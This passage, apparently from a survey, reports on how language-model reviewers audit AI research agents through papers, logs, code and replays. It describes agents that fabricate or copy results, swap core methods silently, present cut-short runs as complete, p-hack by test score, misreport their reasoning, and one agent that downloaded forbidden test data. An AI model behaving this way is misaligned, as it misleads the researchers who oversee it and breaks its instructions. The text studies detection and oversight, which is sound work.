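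Some of the labels are wrong or doubtful. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, one person per pair, and judged 166 valid. For most of the other 44, the reviewer agreed that the edit changed the experiment but did not think it clearly made the design worse. The sample deliberately included many pairs that strong models had failed. After correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%.

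The table groups the pairs by how many of three strong models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, were right in both orders.

| Models that were right | Pairs in the benchmark | Reviewed pairs judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 52 of 79 (66%) |
| One | 229 | 32 of 43 (74%) |
| Two | 376 | 44 of 47 (94%) |
| All three | 963 | 38 of 41 (93%) |

The doubtful pairs are concentrated among those that models failed, so the benchmark understates the models' accuracy. The three models averaged about 69% on the whole benchmark. If the reviewed pairs are typical of their rows, the average on valid pairs alone would be about 74%. Bad labels therefore explain some of the failures, but most are real mistakes by the models.

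The human reviewers also found the pairs hard. Before they learned which design had been altered, they preferred the original in only 59% of cases. This figure is not a fair measure of human skill, because the sample was unusually hard and reviewers could answer "unclear".

Other features of the benchmark make the task easier than real reviewing. The two versions differ in only a few words, which shows a model where to look, and the published paper may have been in its training data. Real experiments can also have several flaws at once, so Ebadian and colleagues consider the scores optimistic estimates of how well models would oversee real research.

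The benchmark also evaluates experiments only from their descriptions. A research agent can propose to split the data by person and then write code that splits it by record, and a reviewer that reads only the proposal could not detect the discrepancy.

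## What reviewers gain from logs and code

A reviewer with the code can check whether a research agent split its data as its paper describes. If it also has the logs, it can check whether that code produced the reported numbers and how many other analyses the agent ran. Reviewer models find far more flaws when they have these records, but they still miss some, partly because the records can be long, badly organised or incomplete.

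### What each kind of record can expose

| Record | Flaws it can expose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Bad practice that the authors describe, impossible numbers | Whether the authors did what they describe |
| Code | Leakage in the data split, a method that differs from the paper's | Whether this version of the code produced the results |
| Execution logs | Numbers that no run produced, experiments cut short, a test chosen after a look at the data | Work outside the logged sessions |
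| Abandoned runs | P-hacking, selection by test score | What the agent would have done with different data |
| Data | Duplicates, mixed units, results that do not recompute | Why the agent chose this analysis |

Code is most useful when an agent has replaced the method it was supposed to test. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 attempts by agents to reproduce machine learning research. In five of them, the agent swapped the core method for something trivial. One agent was meant to build a system that retrieves documents and generates answers from them. When the generator failed to compile, the agent substituted an exact-match lookup, and the scores still looked right. In six attempts, the agent changed the experiment without reporting it, for example by training for less time. In 16, the agent stopped early but presented the work as a full validation.

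A finished script usually contains only the analysis the agent kept. If an agent ran twenty regressions and deleted nineteen, the code looks the same as if it had planned only one. A log that includes the deleted runs shows how many tests the agent ran, which a reader needs for a Bonferroni correction. The order of events in the log helps reveal forking paths, since it shows whether the agent plotted the data before it chose the test.

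### Four failures in two AI scientist systems

In September 2025, Luo and colleagues tested two open-source research agents that can turn an idea into a finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The agents' underlying models might have seen any existing dataset in training, so the researchers invented a task. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". For example, the rule might accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red. The agent has to develop a method that predicts the labels.

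The researchers looked for four failures, the first of which was choosing easy benchmarks. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets with disguised names. When the prompt included the best earlier score on each dataset, The AI Scientist v2 chose 47% of its datasets from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% without those scores. Agent Laboratory's choices did not depend on difficulty. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list.

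To test for data leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so that a valid method should score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% to 100% in four of its 20 runs, after using only part of the data or making up its own. Its papers sometimes omitted this. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs and didn't disclose it in either.

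The test for misuse of metrics offered two equally valid measures of accuracy, but errors in the test labels made one look worse. Neither system consistently chose the one that looked better, but their choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the first measure in all 20 runs when the prompt listed them in one order, but usually reported both when the order was reversed.

The clearest failure was selection by test score. Both systems run several experiments and use a language model that has access to the test scores to pick the most promising. Luo and colleagues assembled sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, then reversed only the test scores.

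| Experiment the system picked | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best in training and validation, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation, original test scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst in training and validation, reversed test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

About half the time, The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results because that experiment now had the best test score. A system that ignored test scores would have picked the same experiments both times.

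This is p-hacking with test scores. The highest of several scores is usually partly due to luck, and a reader of the paper sees only that score.

### The paper alone and the full record

Luo and colleagues then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect these failures. For each failure, they assembled 200 research projects, half of which contained it. They gave the model a description of the failure, rules for spotting it, and either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

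| Failure | Paper alone: detection rate | Paper alone: false-alarm rate | With logs and code: detection rate | With logs and code: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the model was right 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. With logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. Its F1 score rose from 0.48 to 0.75. F1, the measure that AbsenceBench also used, depends on the detection rate and on precision, the share of flags that are correct:

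F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

With logs and code, the model flagged about 78 of every 100 flawed projects and 30 of every 100 sound ones. Its precision was therefore 78/108, or 72%, and its F1 score was:

2 × 0.72 × 0.78 / (0.72 + 0.78) ≈ 0.75

A perfect reviewer would have an F1 score of 1, but one that flagged every project in this test would still score 0.67, with a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 50%. The model's 0.75 is not far above that, so the rise in accuracy better measures what it gained.

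Reviewers did poorly with papers alone partly because of how the test was designed. Data leakage and misuse of metrics were too rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them by hand. For leakage, they describe changing the code and updating the logs to match, but they don't mention changing the paper. If the paper stayed the same, no reviewer could have found the leakage in it, though a newer model might do much better with the logs. Reviewers also received the logs and code together, so the test doesn't measure how much each contributed.

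### Models that audit whole runs

In 2026, some research benchmarks began using language models to audit the full record of each run. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents the code and data from five published machine learning projects, but not the projects' new methods, and asked them to beat the existing results. An inspection agent running on GPT-5 then reviewed the logs, file changes and saved versions of the code. Its instructions were to trace every reported score to a computation, look for results combined from incompatible settings, and compare the grading script with the original copy.

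The inspection agent gave verdicts on 46 runs. It passed 15, called 15 suspicious and referred 16 for further review. The researchers checked the suspicious runs, a few of which they had doctored as tests, and found real cheating in all of them. Some agents had copied results from another run or invented them. A suspicious verdict was therefore strong evidence of cheating. The researchers also report that the inspection agent often missed cheating, though they give no figure, so a pass was only weak evidence that a run was honest.

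People checked far more of the verdicts in *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026). Four agents each tried to reproduce one result from each of 100 machine learning papers. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the attempts from logs and saved outputs, and treated the agents' own reports as unverified claims. It never reran the experiments, but when the logs were not enough to settle a question, it wrote code to recalculate the score from the saved outputs.

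Three people graded all 396 runs that started, one person per run, without seeing the model's grades. The model's verdicts on whether the agent had reproduced the result had an F1 score of 0.82 against theirs. That is good agreement, but it would not reveal errors that the model and the human grader shared.

The agents' own reports were much less reliable. They claimed 128 successful reproductions, and the auditor confirmed 73. The agents also erred in different directions. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27. A reader therefore could not correct the reports by discounting every claim equally.

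### Records that a reviewer can search

A complete record can still be hard to use. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a research agent that saves each step as a separate checkpoint, with the question it was working on, a report of the findings and the code. The paper compares the agent's records with those of two other agents that worked on the same problem, classifying stars that vary in brightness. Kosmos, an AI scientist system, left 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and files, and a general coding agent left one large folder of logs, code and outputs.

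The researchers took 50 claims from each agent's final report and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. GPT-5.6-Sol then tried to find the altered claims using the agent's records. It had an F1 score of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints and did worse with the other agents' records. The drop was larger when weaker models did the auditing. Without any records, GPT-5.6-Sol's F1 scores for the three agents were between 0.14 and 0.32, so it must have found few of the altered claims.

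The files contained evidence of many of the flaws that the audits missed. One altered claim about the Kosmos project gave the share of stars with data in a certain colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught the change, because the true figure was in a separate file that the relevant summary only pointed to. The altered report for the coding agent left out a warning that the same validation data was used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this standard form of leakage because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

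Queen and colleagues were testing their own system, and the claims differed from one agent to the next. Every altered claim also contradicted the records, so an auditor could score well by finding contradictions, without being able to tell whether the original research was sound.

The researchers also gave eight people an hour to find errors inserted into a paper. The four who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 errors each. The four who also had the checkpoints and an audit agent found an average of 3.5. The groups are too small for a precise comparison, but the results suggest that code alone is of little use to a human reviewer who is short of time.

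In one case that was not planted, DiscoveryAgent downloaded held-out test data for a protein task despite instructions to avoid it. An audit agent traced the download to a specific round of the research. The researchers restored the checkpoint from the end of the fifth round, tightened DiscoveryAgent's restrictions and continued from there.

### Querying a finished model

When a study produces a predictive model, a reviewer can also test the model directly. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict what happens to patients after a stroke. They then made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an implausible jump in risk at a certain age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

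GPT-6 Astra audited each copy three times. It could not see the code, the training data or the inside of the model, but it could enter data for invented patients and read the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses involved the same copy, which had the weakest of the reversed effects. A fixed script that also relied only on queries found all 24 flaws.

The script had an advantage because it was written to look for three specific kinds of flaw and included a list of established risk factors. The language model's prompt also named the three kinds, but the model had to supply the medical knowledge itself. Neither result shows how well a reviewer would find a flaw nobody anticipated.

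The language model also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of those described real but small jumps in the predictions, while 15% of the checked reports described something the researchers could not find in the audited model. The planted flaw was listed first in 68 of the 69 successful audits, which would help a reader with little time. However, 21 of the 24 audits of models without planted flaws also listed at least one problem.

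Reviewers who can only query a model can learn how it behaves but not how the researchers arrived at it, such as whether they trained 100 models and published the one with the best test score.

### Better models and fixed checks

The stroke study raises the question of when a language model adds anything beyond a fixed check. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, November 2026) compared fixed checks with language models on scientific results and data. For the results, Dong built sets of files, each with a program, a log of its run, a results file and a report. In 49 faulty sets the files disagreed with one another, and in another 25 the same wrong number appeared in the log, the results file and the report.

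A program that traced each reported number to its source caught all 49 inconsistencies but none of the 25 consistent errors. GPT-5.6-Terra, which read each set four times, flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the correct answer from the code. Two of the 23 flags were based on wrong calculations. The model also flagged 12 of the 74 sets that were supposed to be sound, but eight of these flags correctly identified mistakes that Dong had made in building the sets.

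On data tables, the language model and the fixed checks complemented each other:

| Reviewer | Faulty tables flagged | Clean tables flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program written from the data's documentation | 92 of 140 | 0 of 140 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 |
| Both together | 112 of 140 | 4 of 140 |

The language model found some mixed units and swapped columns that the program missed. It flagged one table because three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6 picometres. But it found none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows. A few lines of code can find exact copies, so reviewers have little reason to rely on a language model for that.

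The wording of the task description strongly affected reviews of scientific code. Each program solved one step of a larger problem. When the description opened with the whole problem, GPT-5.6-Terra flagged 88% of the faulty programs and 69% of the correct ones over eight readings, partly because it objected that one step did not solve everything. When the description focused on the step, the figures fell to 73% and 36%. The files were the same both times, so having the code doesn't help much if the reviewer misunderstands what the code is for.

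Dong also compared models on general programming tasks. A better model clearly helped in one comparison, where GPT-6 Astra found 11.5 percentage points more of the faulty programs than GPT-5.6-Terra over four readings each, with about the same rate of false alarms. The comparison between GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on which problems Dong counted. When only problems that a model marked as serious enough to block the program counted, GPT-5.6-Terra found 30% of the faulty programs over eight readings, 26 points more than Sonnet. When every problem raised counted, Sonnet found 59% and GPT-5.6-Terra 35%, although Sonnet then had more false alarms too.

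Some faults were probably impossible for any reviewer to find, because nothing the reviewer received defined the correct answer. Three families of models missed 57 of the 110 faulty programs entirely, and two model raters judged that in 44 of these the instructions did not determine the correct answer.

A model's reading of the code matters most when a plausible number comes from the wrong experiment. Yu and colleagues removed parts of their auditing system one at a time and scored the reproductions out of 100. The average score fell by 0.7 points without the numerical check and by 5.5 points without the check of whether the experiment's logic matched the original paper. These scores measure the quality of the reproductions, not detection rates, but they suggest that checking the final numbers does little by itself.

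### Long traces, missing runs and cost

The logs in Garikaparthi and colleagues' study contained more than 40 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, which is more than people could realistically read. The inspection agent processed about a million tokens per run, at an average cost of $0.59. Each run in Salunkhe and colleagues' study cost about $12 to carry out, mostly for computing time. The studies differ, but reading a record seems much cheaper than repeating the research. Human review is harder to avoid, since the inspection agent referred about a third of its runs to people.

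Missing runs are a more serious problem than long ones. A user can start a research agent twenty times on the same data and submit only the session that produced a significant result. That session's log may be complete and accurate but would contain no record of the other nineteen. To detect this, journals would need a list of every session that used the data, including the ones that failed, and even that list would omit analyses the user ran on another computer.

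### Why the environment should keep the record

A record is also weaker evidence if the agent under review wrote it. An agent that writes both the log and the report can put the same wrong number in each, as with Dong's 25 consistent errors, and a program that only compares them will find nothing wrong. Even without trying to deceive anyone, the agent may leave out failed attempts when it summarises a long project.

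Agents' summaries of their own work are common. In Garikaparthi and colleagues' system, the agent writes a progress note when the conversation approaches 140,000 tokens, then continues from that note. DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints include reports by its own agents. These summaries help reviewers find evidence, but reviewers also need the original outputs that the summaries describe.

The software environment that runs the agent's commands is better placed than the agent to keep their outputs. It can save every command, the time it ran, the version of the code and the full output, including for failed runs, where the agent cannot edit or delete them. Garikaparthi and colleagues' environment logs commands, edits and outputs automatically. It also prompts the agent to save versions of its work, but this depends on the agent's cooperation.

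Automatic logging proves that a program printed a number, but the number can still be wrong. If the agent writes a script that prints "accuracy: 94%" without testing anything, the environment will record that output accurately. To catch the false result, the reviewer has to read the script or recalculate the accuracy from the saved predictions.

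## Rerunning a research agent to measure its selective reporting

A complete log can show every analysis that a research agent ran, but not what the agent would have done with different data. Gelman and Loken argue in their work on forking paths that the p-value depends on those hypothetical choices. Nobody can observe them for human analysts, who can't forget the data and start again, but researchers can reset an agent and give it a new dataset as often as they like. Gunsilius and colleagues do this to measure how far an agent's choice of analysis depends on the results, and to correct the p-value it reports.

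### How often agents select favourable results

To count false findings, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each dataset had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and psychological distress, measured after 6 and 12 months. The agent had to deliver one persuasive finding, and could choose the outcome, the follow-up, the participants to include and the regression details. It also had to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

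A single test chosen in advance would be significant on about 5% of these datasets. In November 2026, the agents did so much more often:

| Agent | Datasets with a significant result |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

Testing each of the 18 outcomes once would produce at least one significant result on about 60% of datasets if the outcomes were independent, and on fewer if they were correlated. The first three agents therefore probably also searched through subgroups and alternative regressions. When Sol, Sonnet and Opus counted their own tests, the median counts were between 312 and 378.

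The agents were no more careful with real data. The researchers took data from three published economics experiments and either shuffled who had received the treatment or invented a treatment that nobody received. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of the 102 resulting datasets.

### Many agents on one question

Before research agents existed, social scientists studied how analysts influence results by giving many teams the same data. In one study, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and a later analysis found that the results were associated with the researchers' own views on immigration.

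In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same question and data to two agents, Claude Code running on Opus 4.7 and Codex running on GPT-5.5. Each agent completed 20 independent runs. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex 359, compared with 342 from 20 of the human teams. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones, and in all three groups most confidence intervals included zero.

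The study separates the design choices in an analysis, such as which countries to include and how to measure immigration, from the verdict. The verdict comes from applying a rule to the estimates, for example that the hypothesis has support if four of six estimates are negative and significant.

When the researchers gave the agents an anti-immigration point of view, the agents changed their methods, but their overall estimates and verdicts stayed about the same. When Claude Code was instructed to look for support for the hypothesis, the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the distribution of its estimates barely changed. It reached these verdicts by omitting the decision rule rather than loosening it. A reviewer that checked every coefficient against the code would have found nothing wrong, because the bias entered when the agent drew its conclusion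 from the coefficients.

That result comes from one question and one of the two agents, and such findings can quickly become outdated. Miao and colleagues had reported that agents given pro- or anti-immigration personas reached conclusions on this topic that matched their personas. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Sonnet 4.6: 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found significant negative effects, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found significant positive ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. But GPT-6-Luna also found something significant on 98% of the datasets with no effects, so a model whose results aren't biased by a persona may still be biased by other pressures.

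### The selection multiplier

Suppose an agent reports an analysis with p = 0.03. Another dataset counts as favourable if the same analysis would give a p-value of 0.03 or less there. The selection multiplier compares how often the agent chooses the analysis on favourable datasets with how often it chooses it overall:

multiplier = P(agent chooses the analysis | p-value ≤ 0.03) / P(agent chooses the analysis)

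A multiplier of 1 means the agent would have chosen this analysis just as often whatever its p-value. A multiplier of 2 means it chooses the analysis twice as often on favourable datasets as in general.

The corrected p-value answers a narrower question than the ordinary one. If there is no effect, and the agent has chosen this analysis, how often would the p-value be 0.03 or less? Bayes' rule gives the answer:

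P(p-value ≤ 0.03 | chosen) = P(p-value ≤ 0.03) × P(chosen | p-value ≤ 0.03) / P(chosen)

The first term on the right is simply 0.03, because a valid test chosen in advance gives a p-value that low on 3% of datasets with no effect. The remaining fraction is the multiplier. So the corrected p-value is the reported one times the multiplier, which is the formula that Gunsilius and colleagues derive. With a multiplier of 2:

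corrected p-value = 0.03 × 2 = 0.06

Counting leads to the same result. Out of 1,000 datasets with no effect, the analysis gives a p-value of 0.03 or less on 30. Suppose the agent reports this analysis on 200 of the 1,000 datasets (20%), including 12 of those 30 (40%). Then 12 of the 200 reported p-values, or 6%, are 0.03 or less.

The formula also covers ordinary p-hacking. An agent that always reports the smallest p-value of 20 independent tests has a multiplier of about 15 at p = 0.03. Its corrected p-value is about 0.46, which is the chance of getting at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower in 20 such tests.

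### Estimating the multiplier with replays

Because 1,000 fresh datasets aren't available, Gunsilius and colleagues draw random subsamples from the original dataset, usually a tenth of its size. They first run the agent's finished code on each subsample and sort the subsamples into favourable and unfavourable. Then, in what they call a replay, they reset the agent, give it the original instructions and one of the subsamples, and let it redo the whole analysis.

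At the end of each replay, the agent states its statistical model and null hypothesis, then compares them with those of the original run. If *a* is the share of favourable replays that arrive at the original analysis, and *b* is the share of unfavourable replays that do so, then:

corrected p = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The denominator, p × a + (1 − p) × b, is the agent's overall chance of choosing the analysis, so this is the same formula as before.

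Sorting the subsamples first saves a lot of computing. When p = 0.03 and there is no effect, only about 3 in 100 subsamples are favourable, so an agent replayed on random subsamples would rarely get one. Running finished code also takes far less time than running an agent. In some of the experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as its code took to run.

The subsamples have to look like real datasets. The bootstrap, the usual method for imitating new data, draws some rows more than once, and an agent could detect the duplicates and change its behaviour. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore never repeat a row within a subsample. They also update the sample size in the data's documentation, because agents in early trials detected that it didn't match the number of rows and spent part of their analysis trying to explain the difference.

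### Tests of the correction

The researchers first tried the method on a simple selection rule instead of an agent, so that they could calculate the exact answer. Given six p-values, the rule picked the smallest 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. Without correction, it would produce a false positive about 22% of the time. With 100 replays on each type of subsample, the replay correction reduced this to 4.2% and gave the same decision as the exact correction in 98% of cases.

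They then applied it to GPT-6-Luna, including on simulated trials where the programme really did raise employment:

| Data | Significant by the agent's own p-value | Significant after correction | Significant by a test chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% expected |
| Three published studies, no effect | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% expected |
| Simulated trial, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
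| Simulated trial, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The correction removed nearly all the false findings, but the corrected test also missed half of the smaller real effects. Some of these misses occurred because the agent reported an outcome that had no real effect, which it did for 12 of the 99 datasets in the third row. For the other 87, the corrected test found the effect 56.3% of the time.

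The 5.1% error rate in the first row is low partly because the method cautiously treats a result as not significant when it can't estimate a multiplier. This happened on 19 of the 99 datasets, where the agent never returned to its original analysis in 640 replays. Where the method could estimate a multiplier, the median was 19, so a reported p-value would have to be below about 0.0026 to stay under 0.05 after multiplication.

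### Sound analyses and selected results

Gunsilius and colleagues also applied the method to a famous study of the minimum wage. In the 1990s, David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05. Gunsilius's team gave the data to GPT-6-Luna and asked for the strongest finding it could justify. The model reported that the increase had added 2.97 full-time-equivalent jobs per restaurant, with p = 0.025.

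In the replays, the agent chose the same analysis on 143 of 1,135 favourable subsamples (12.6%) and 133 of 1,850 unfavourable ones (7.2%). That gives a multiplier of 1.72 and a corrected p-value of 0.043. The upper confidence limit for that p-value was 0.052, so the finding narrowly failed the researchers' test.

A reviewer model would probably not have objected to any of this. GPT-6.1-Sol judged 98.5% of the replays' analyses methodologically sound, and the figure rose to 99.5% after Claude Opus 5.5 audited its verdicts. Yet the agents were at least twice as likely to choose a given employment measure when it gave the most significant result, and the same was true of their choice of whether to adjust for differences between restaurant chains. For one option, they were 12.6 times as likely. A reviewer can judge every analysis correctly and still miss this selection, because the pattern shows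 up only across many datasets.

The agent's explanations are also unreliable. In a separate test on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes and reported the one with the clearest negative estimate. Early in its log, it had described the extra regressions as a "breadth check" that would not affect its choice of model. The replays gave a multiplier of 2.42, which raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, so the finding remained statistically significant after the correction.

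Miao and colleagues had proposed a different check, which compares a result with the other analyses that agents consider on the same data. About 12% of 811 analyses had a test statistic at least as negative as the immigration result, so the result was ordinary by that standard. But an agent can still report a result that is typical for its dataset because the p-value is low, and only replays on different data can measure that selection.

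Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved differently on the minimum-wage data. Its multiplier was almost exactly 1, and in its run on the full data it declined to lead with the smallest p-value from about 30 results. It may have recognized the data and been more careful, since it named Card and Krueger's paper in 18.7% of its logs. But the multiplier was still only 1.01 when the researchers disguised the data. The same model reported significant results on 74% of the simulated datasets with no effects, so a model's good behavior on one task is weak evidence that it will behave well on another.

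### Why agents' own corrections fail

Agents sometimes correct for multiple tests without being asked. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted the 26 regressions it had run and applied the Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni. This raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The replay method raised the same p-value to 0.053.

Bonferroni and Holm both assume that the analyst fixed the list of tests before seeing the data, but Sol's list depended on what it found. Sol counted from 6 to 194 tests on subsamples, and from 12 to 1,252 in 200 runs on data with a shuffled treatment. In 25% to 36% of its replays, it chose an analysis outside the original 26. A valid list would have to include every analysis that the agent might report on some dataset, and the replays had already produced 129. Correcting for even 38 would raise a p-value of 0.027 to 1.

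Sol's list was therefore too short to give a guarantee, but correcting for it still eliminated the finding. Counting tests also applies the same correction to every analysis. An agent may use one measure of employment by default, whatever the result, and turn to another only when it is significant. The default measure needs little correction, while the other needs a lot.

In the simulated trials with no effects, Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected the p-values for nearly all of their significant findings, but GPT-6-Luna did so for only 58%. None of the four gave the corrected p-value as its headline result. It appeared in the opening of the written report for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, depending on the agent.

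Sol reported the same analysis on 49 simulated datasets that contained a real effect. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of these runs and made no correction in the other nine. It kept 30 of the 49 findings, whereas a correction based on how often it selected that analysis would have kept 39. In three of the uncorrected runs, Sol kept findings with p-values in a range that it rejected in the corrected runs, so whether a finding was kept depended partly on whether Sol happened to make a correction.

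### What replays cost and what they cannot catch

Each replay is a complete agent session. The tests on the three published studies used 240 replays per dataset, and the minimum-wage analysis used 3,000. Miao and colleagues reported a cost of $1.68 per session with a different agent. At that rate, the replays would cost about $400 per dataset and $5,000 for the minimum-wage analysis. A journal could afford this for a few important papers but not for every submission. It would also need access to the same model with the same tools and instructions, which may be impossible once a company has retired the model.

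The method works best when the request is narrow. An agent that can look for anything of interest may rarely choose the same analysis twice, leaving too few matches in the replays to estimate a multiplier. The data must also consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries. Gunsilius and colleagues exclude time series and spatial data, where neighbouring observations affect each other.

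An effect that stands out among 2,000 people can disappear among 200, so an agent may report selectively in different ways on the subsamples than on the full dataset. The method assumes that the multiplier is about the same at both sizes, or larger in the subsamples. If that assumption is wrong, more replays can't fix the error. The subsamples also come from the same dataset that led the agent to its choice. The researchers prove a limit on the resulting distortion, but that limit is 34 percentage points for an analysis that the agent chooses 10% of the time, with subsamples a tenth of the full size. The evidence that the method works at these settings therefore comes mainly from the simulations.

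Even a perfect estimate of the multiplier would correct only for the agent's selection. The method assumes that the p-value would have been valid if the analysis had been chosen in advance. If the data contain mislabelled patients, the subsamples will too, and code that leaks test data into training will do so on every subsample. The method also relies on the agent to describe its analysis truthfully, although a stronger model can check whether two descriptions match, as GPT-6.1-Sol did for the minimum-wage replays. Finally, the method corrects the p-value but not the effect size, which selection also tends to exaggerate.

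The correction's largest gap may be that it can miss selection by the user. It assumes that the user wrote the prompt without looking at the data and never changed it. If the user reads the first result, asks the agent to try again without the older participants and submits the second report, the replays won't repeat that selection. Replaying the final prompt could even give a multiplier of 1, because the agent may choose the requested analysis every time.

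### Preregistering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues address selective reporting by human researchers in studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument. They propose registering an analysis, then running it on the next eligible model to be released. The registration has to specify the prompts, settings, statistical test and handling of unusable answers. It also needs a rule for which new models are eligible, precise enough for an outsider to apply. Otherwise researchers could skip a model whose results they didn't like.

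In one of their two tests, models judged whether people or AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020, before language models were widely available. The researchers assumed that people had written all of them and counted a configuration as p-hacked if the model labelled at least 3% as AI. In the other test, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody had intervened between the two days, so the second should have been lower about half the time. The researchers counted a configuration as p-hacked in this test if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

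| Test | Configurations that passed the threshold | Failed on the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice by registering the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of seven configurations that had passed a threshold on the previous model, only one passed it on Grok 4.20.

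The food-diary result is less impressive than it looks, because 53% of 100 pairs is easy to reach by chance. In the published results, 44 of 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) reached 53%. Of the configurations that passed on one model, 27% passed again on the next. A configuration that worked once was hardly more likely than any other to work again, which supports the claim that such results do not transfer but also suggests that many of the supposed p-hacks were noise. Only two of the 184 results reached 59%, the level required by a one-sided test at the 5% significance level.

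A researcher could try to get around the protocol by registering the configuration that looked most promising. In simulations of two such strategies, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of attempts, and at least 50% when the models were restricted to a single company, although some of those groups were small. In the food-diary test, it detected real effects about as often as a second measurement with the same model would. The median wait for the next eligible release was about ten days.

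Using a newer model without registering anything would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that passed a threshold, and a researcher free to search could have found it. Registering many configurations in private and revealing only the successful one would also defeat the protocol. Public registries discourage this by blocking near-identical entries or eventually making every registration public.

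Thomas and colleagues suggest building the protocol into research agents, but their experiments covered only models that label data. If the next model does the analysis, a registered prompt stops the user from rewording the request after seeing the results, but the agent can still search the data for a significant result. Replays could measure that search, and registration would supply the fixed prompt that replays need. Neither study tested registration and replays together.

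## False alarms and the base rate of flaws

An editor who receives a flag from a reviewer model needs to know how likely the flag is to be correct. That depends on how often the model flags sound papers and how common the flaw is, as well as on the model's detection rate.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a journal receives 2,000 papers and 5% of them, or 100, have a particular flaw. A reviewer model catches 75% of the flawed papers and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones. It therefore flags 75 flawed papers and 380 sound ones:

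share of flagged papers that are flawed = 75 / (75 + 380) ≈ 16%

The model finds most of the flaws, but about five in six of the papers it flags are sound. Finding every flaw would raise the share of flagged papers that are flawed to only 21% (100 of 480). Cutting the false-alarm rate to 2% would raise it to about 66% (75 of 113), because the model would then flag only 38 sound papers.

In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio of a flag is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. With a 75% detection rate, that ratio is 3.75 if the false-alarm rate is 20% and 37.5 if it is 2%. If the two rates are equal, a flag gives the editor no information about whether a flaw is present. Pradhan and Goley's models had equal rates because they criticised every claim they reviewed, valid or not.

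The table shows how the base rate affects the result when the model catches 75% of flaws.

| Base rate | Flagged papers that are flawed, 20% false alarms | Flagged papers that are flawed, 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 27% |
| 5% | 16% | 66% |
| 20% | 48% | 90% |
| 50% | 79% | 97% |

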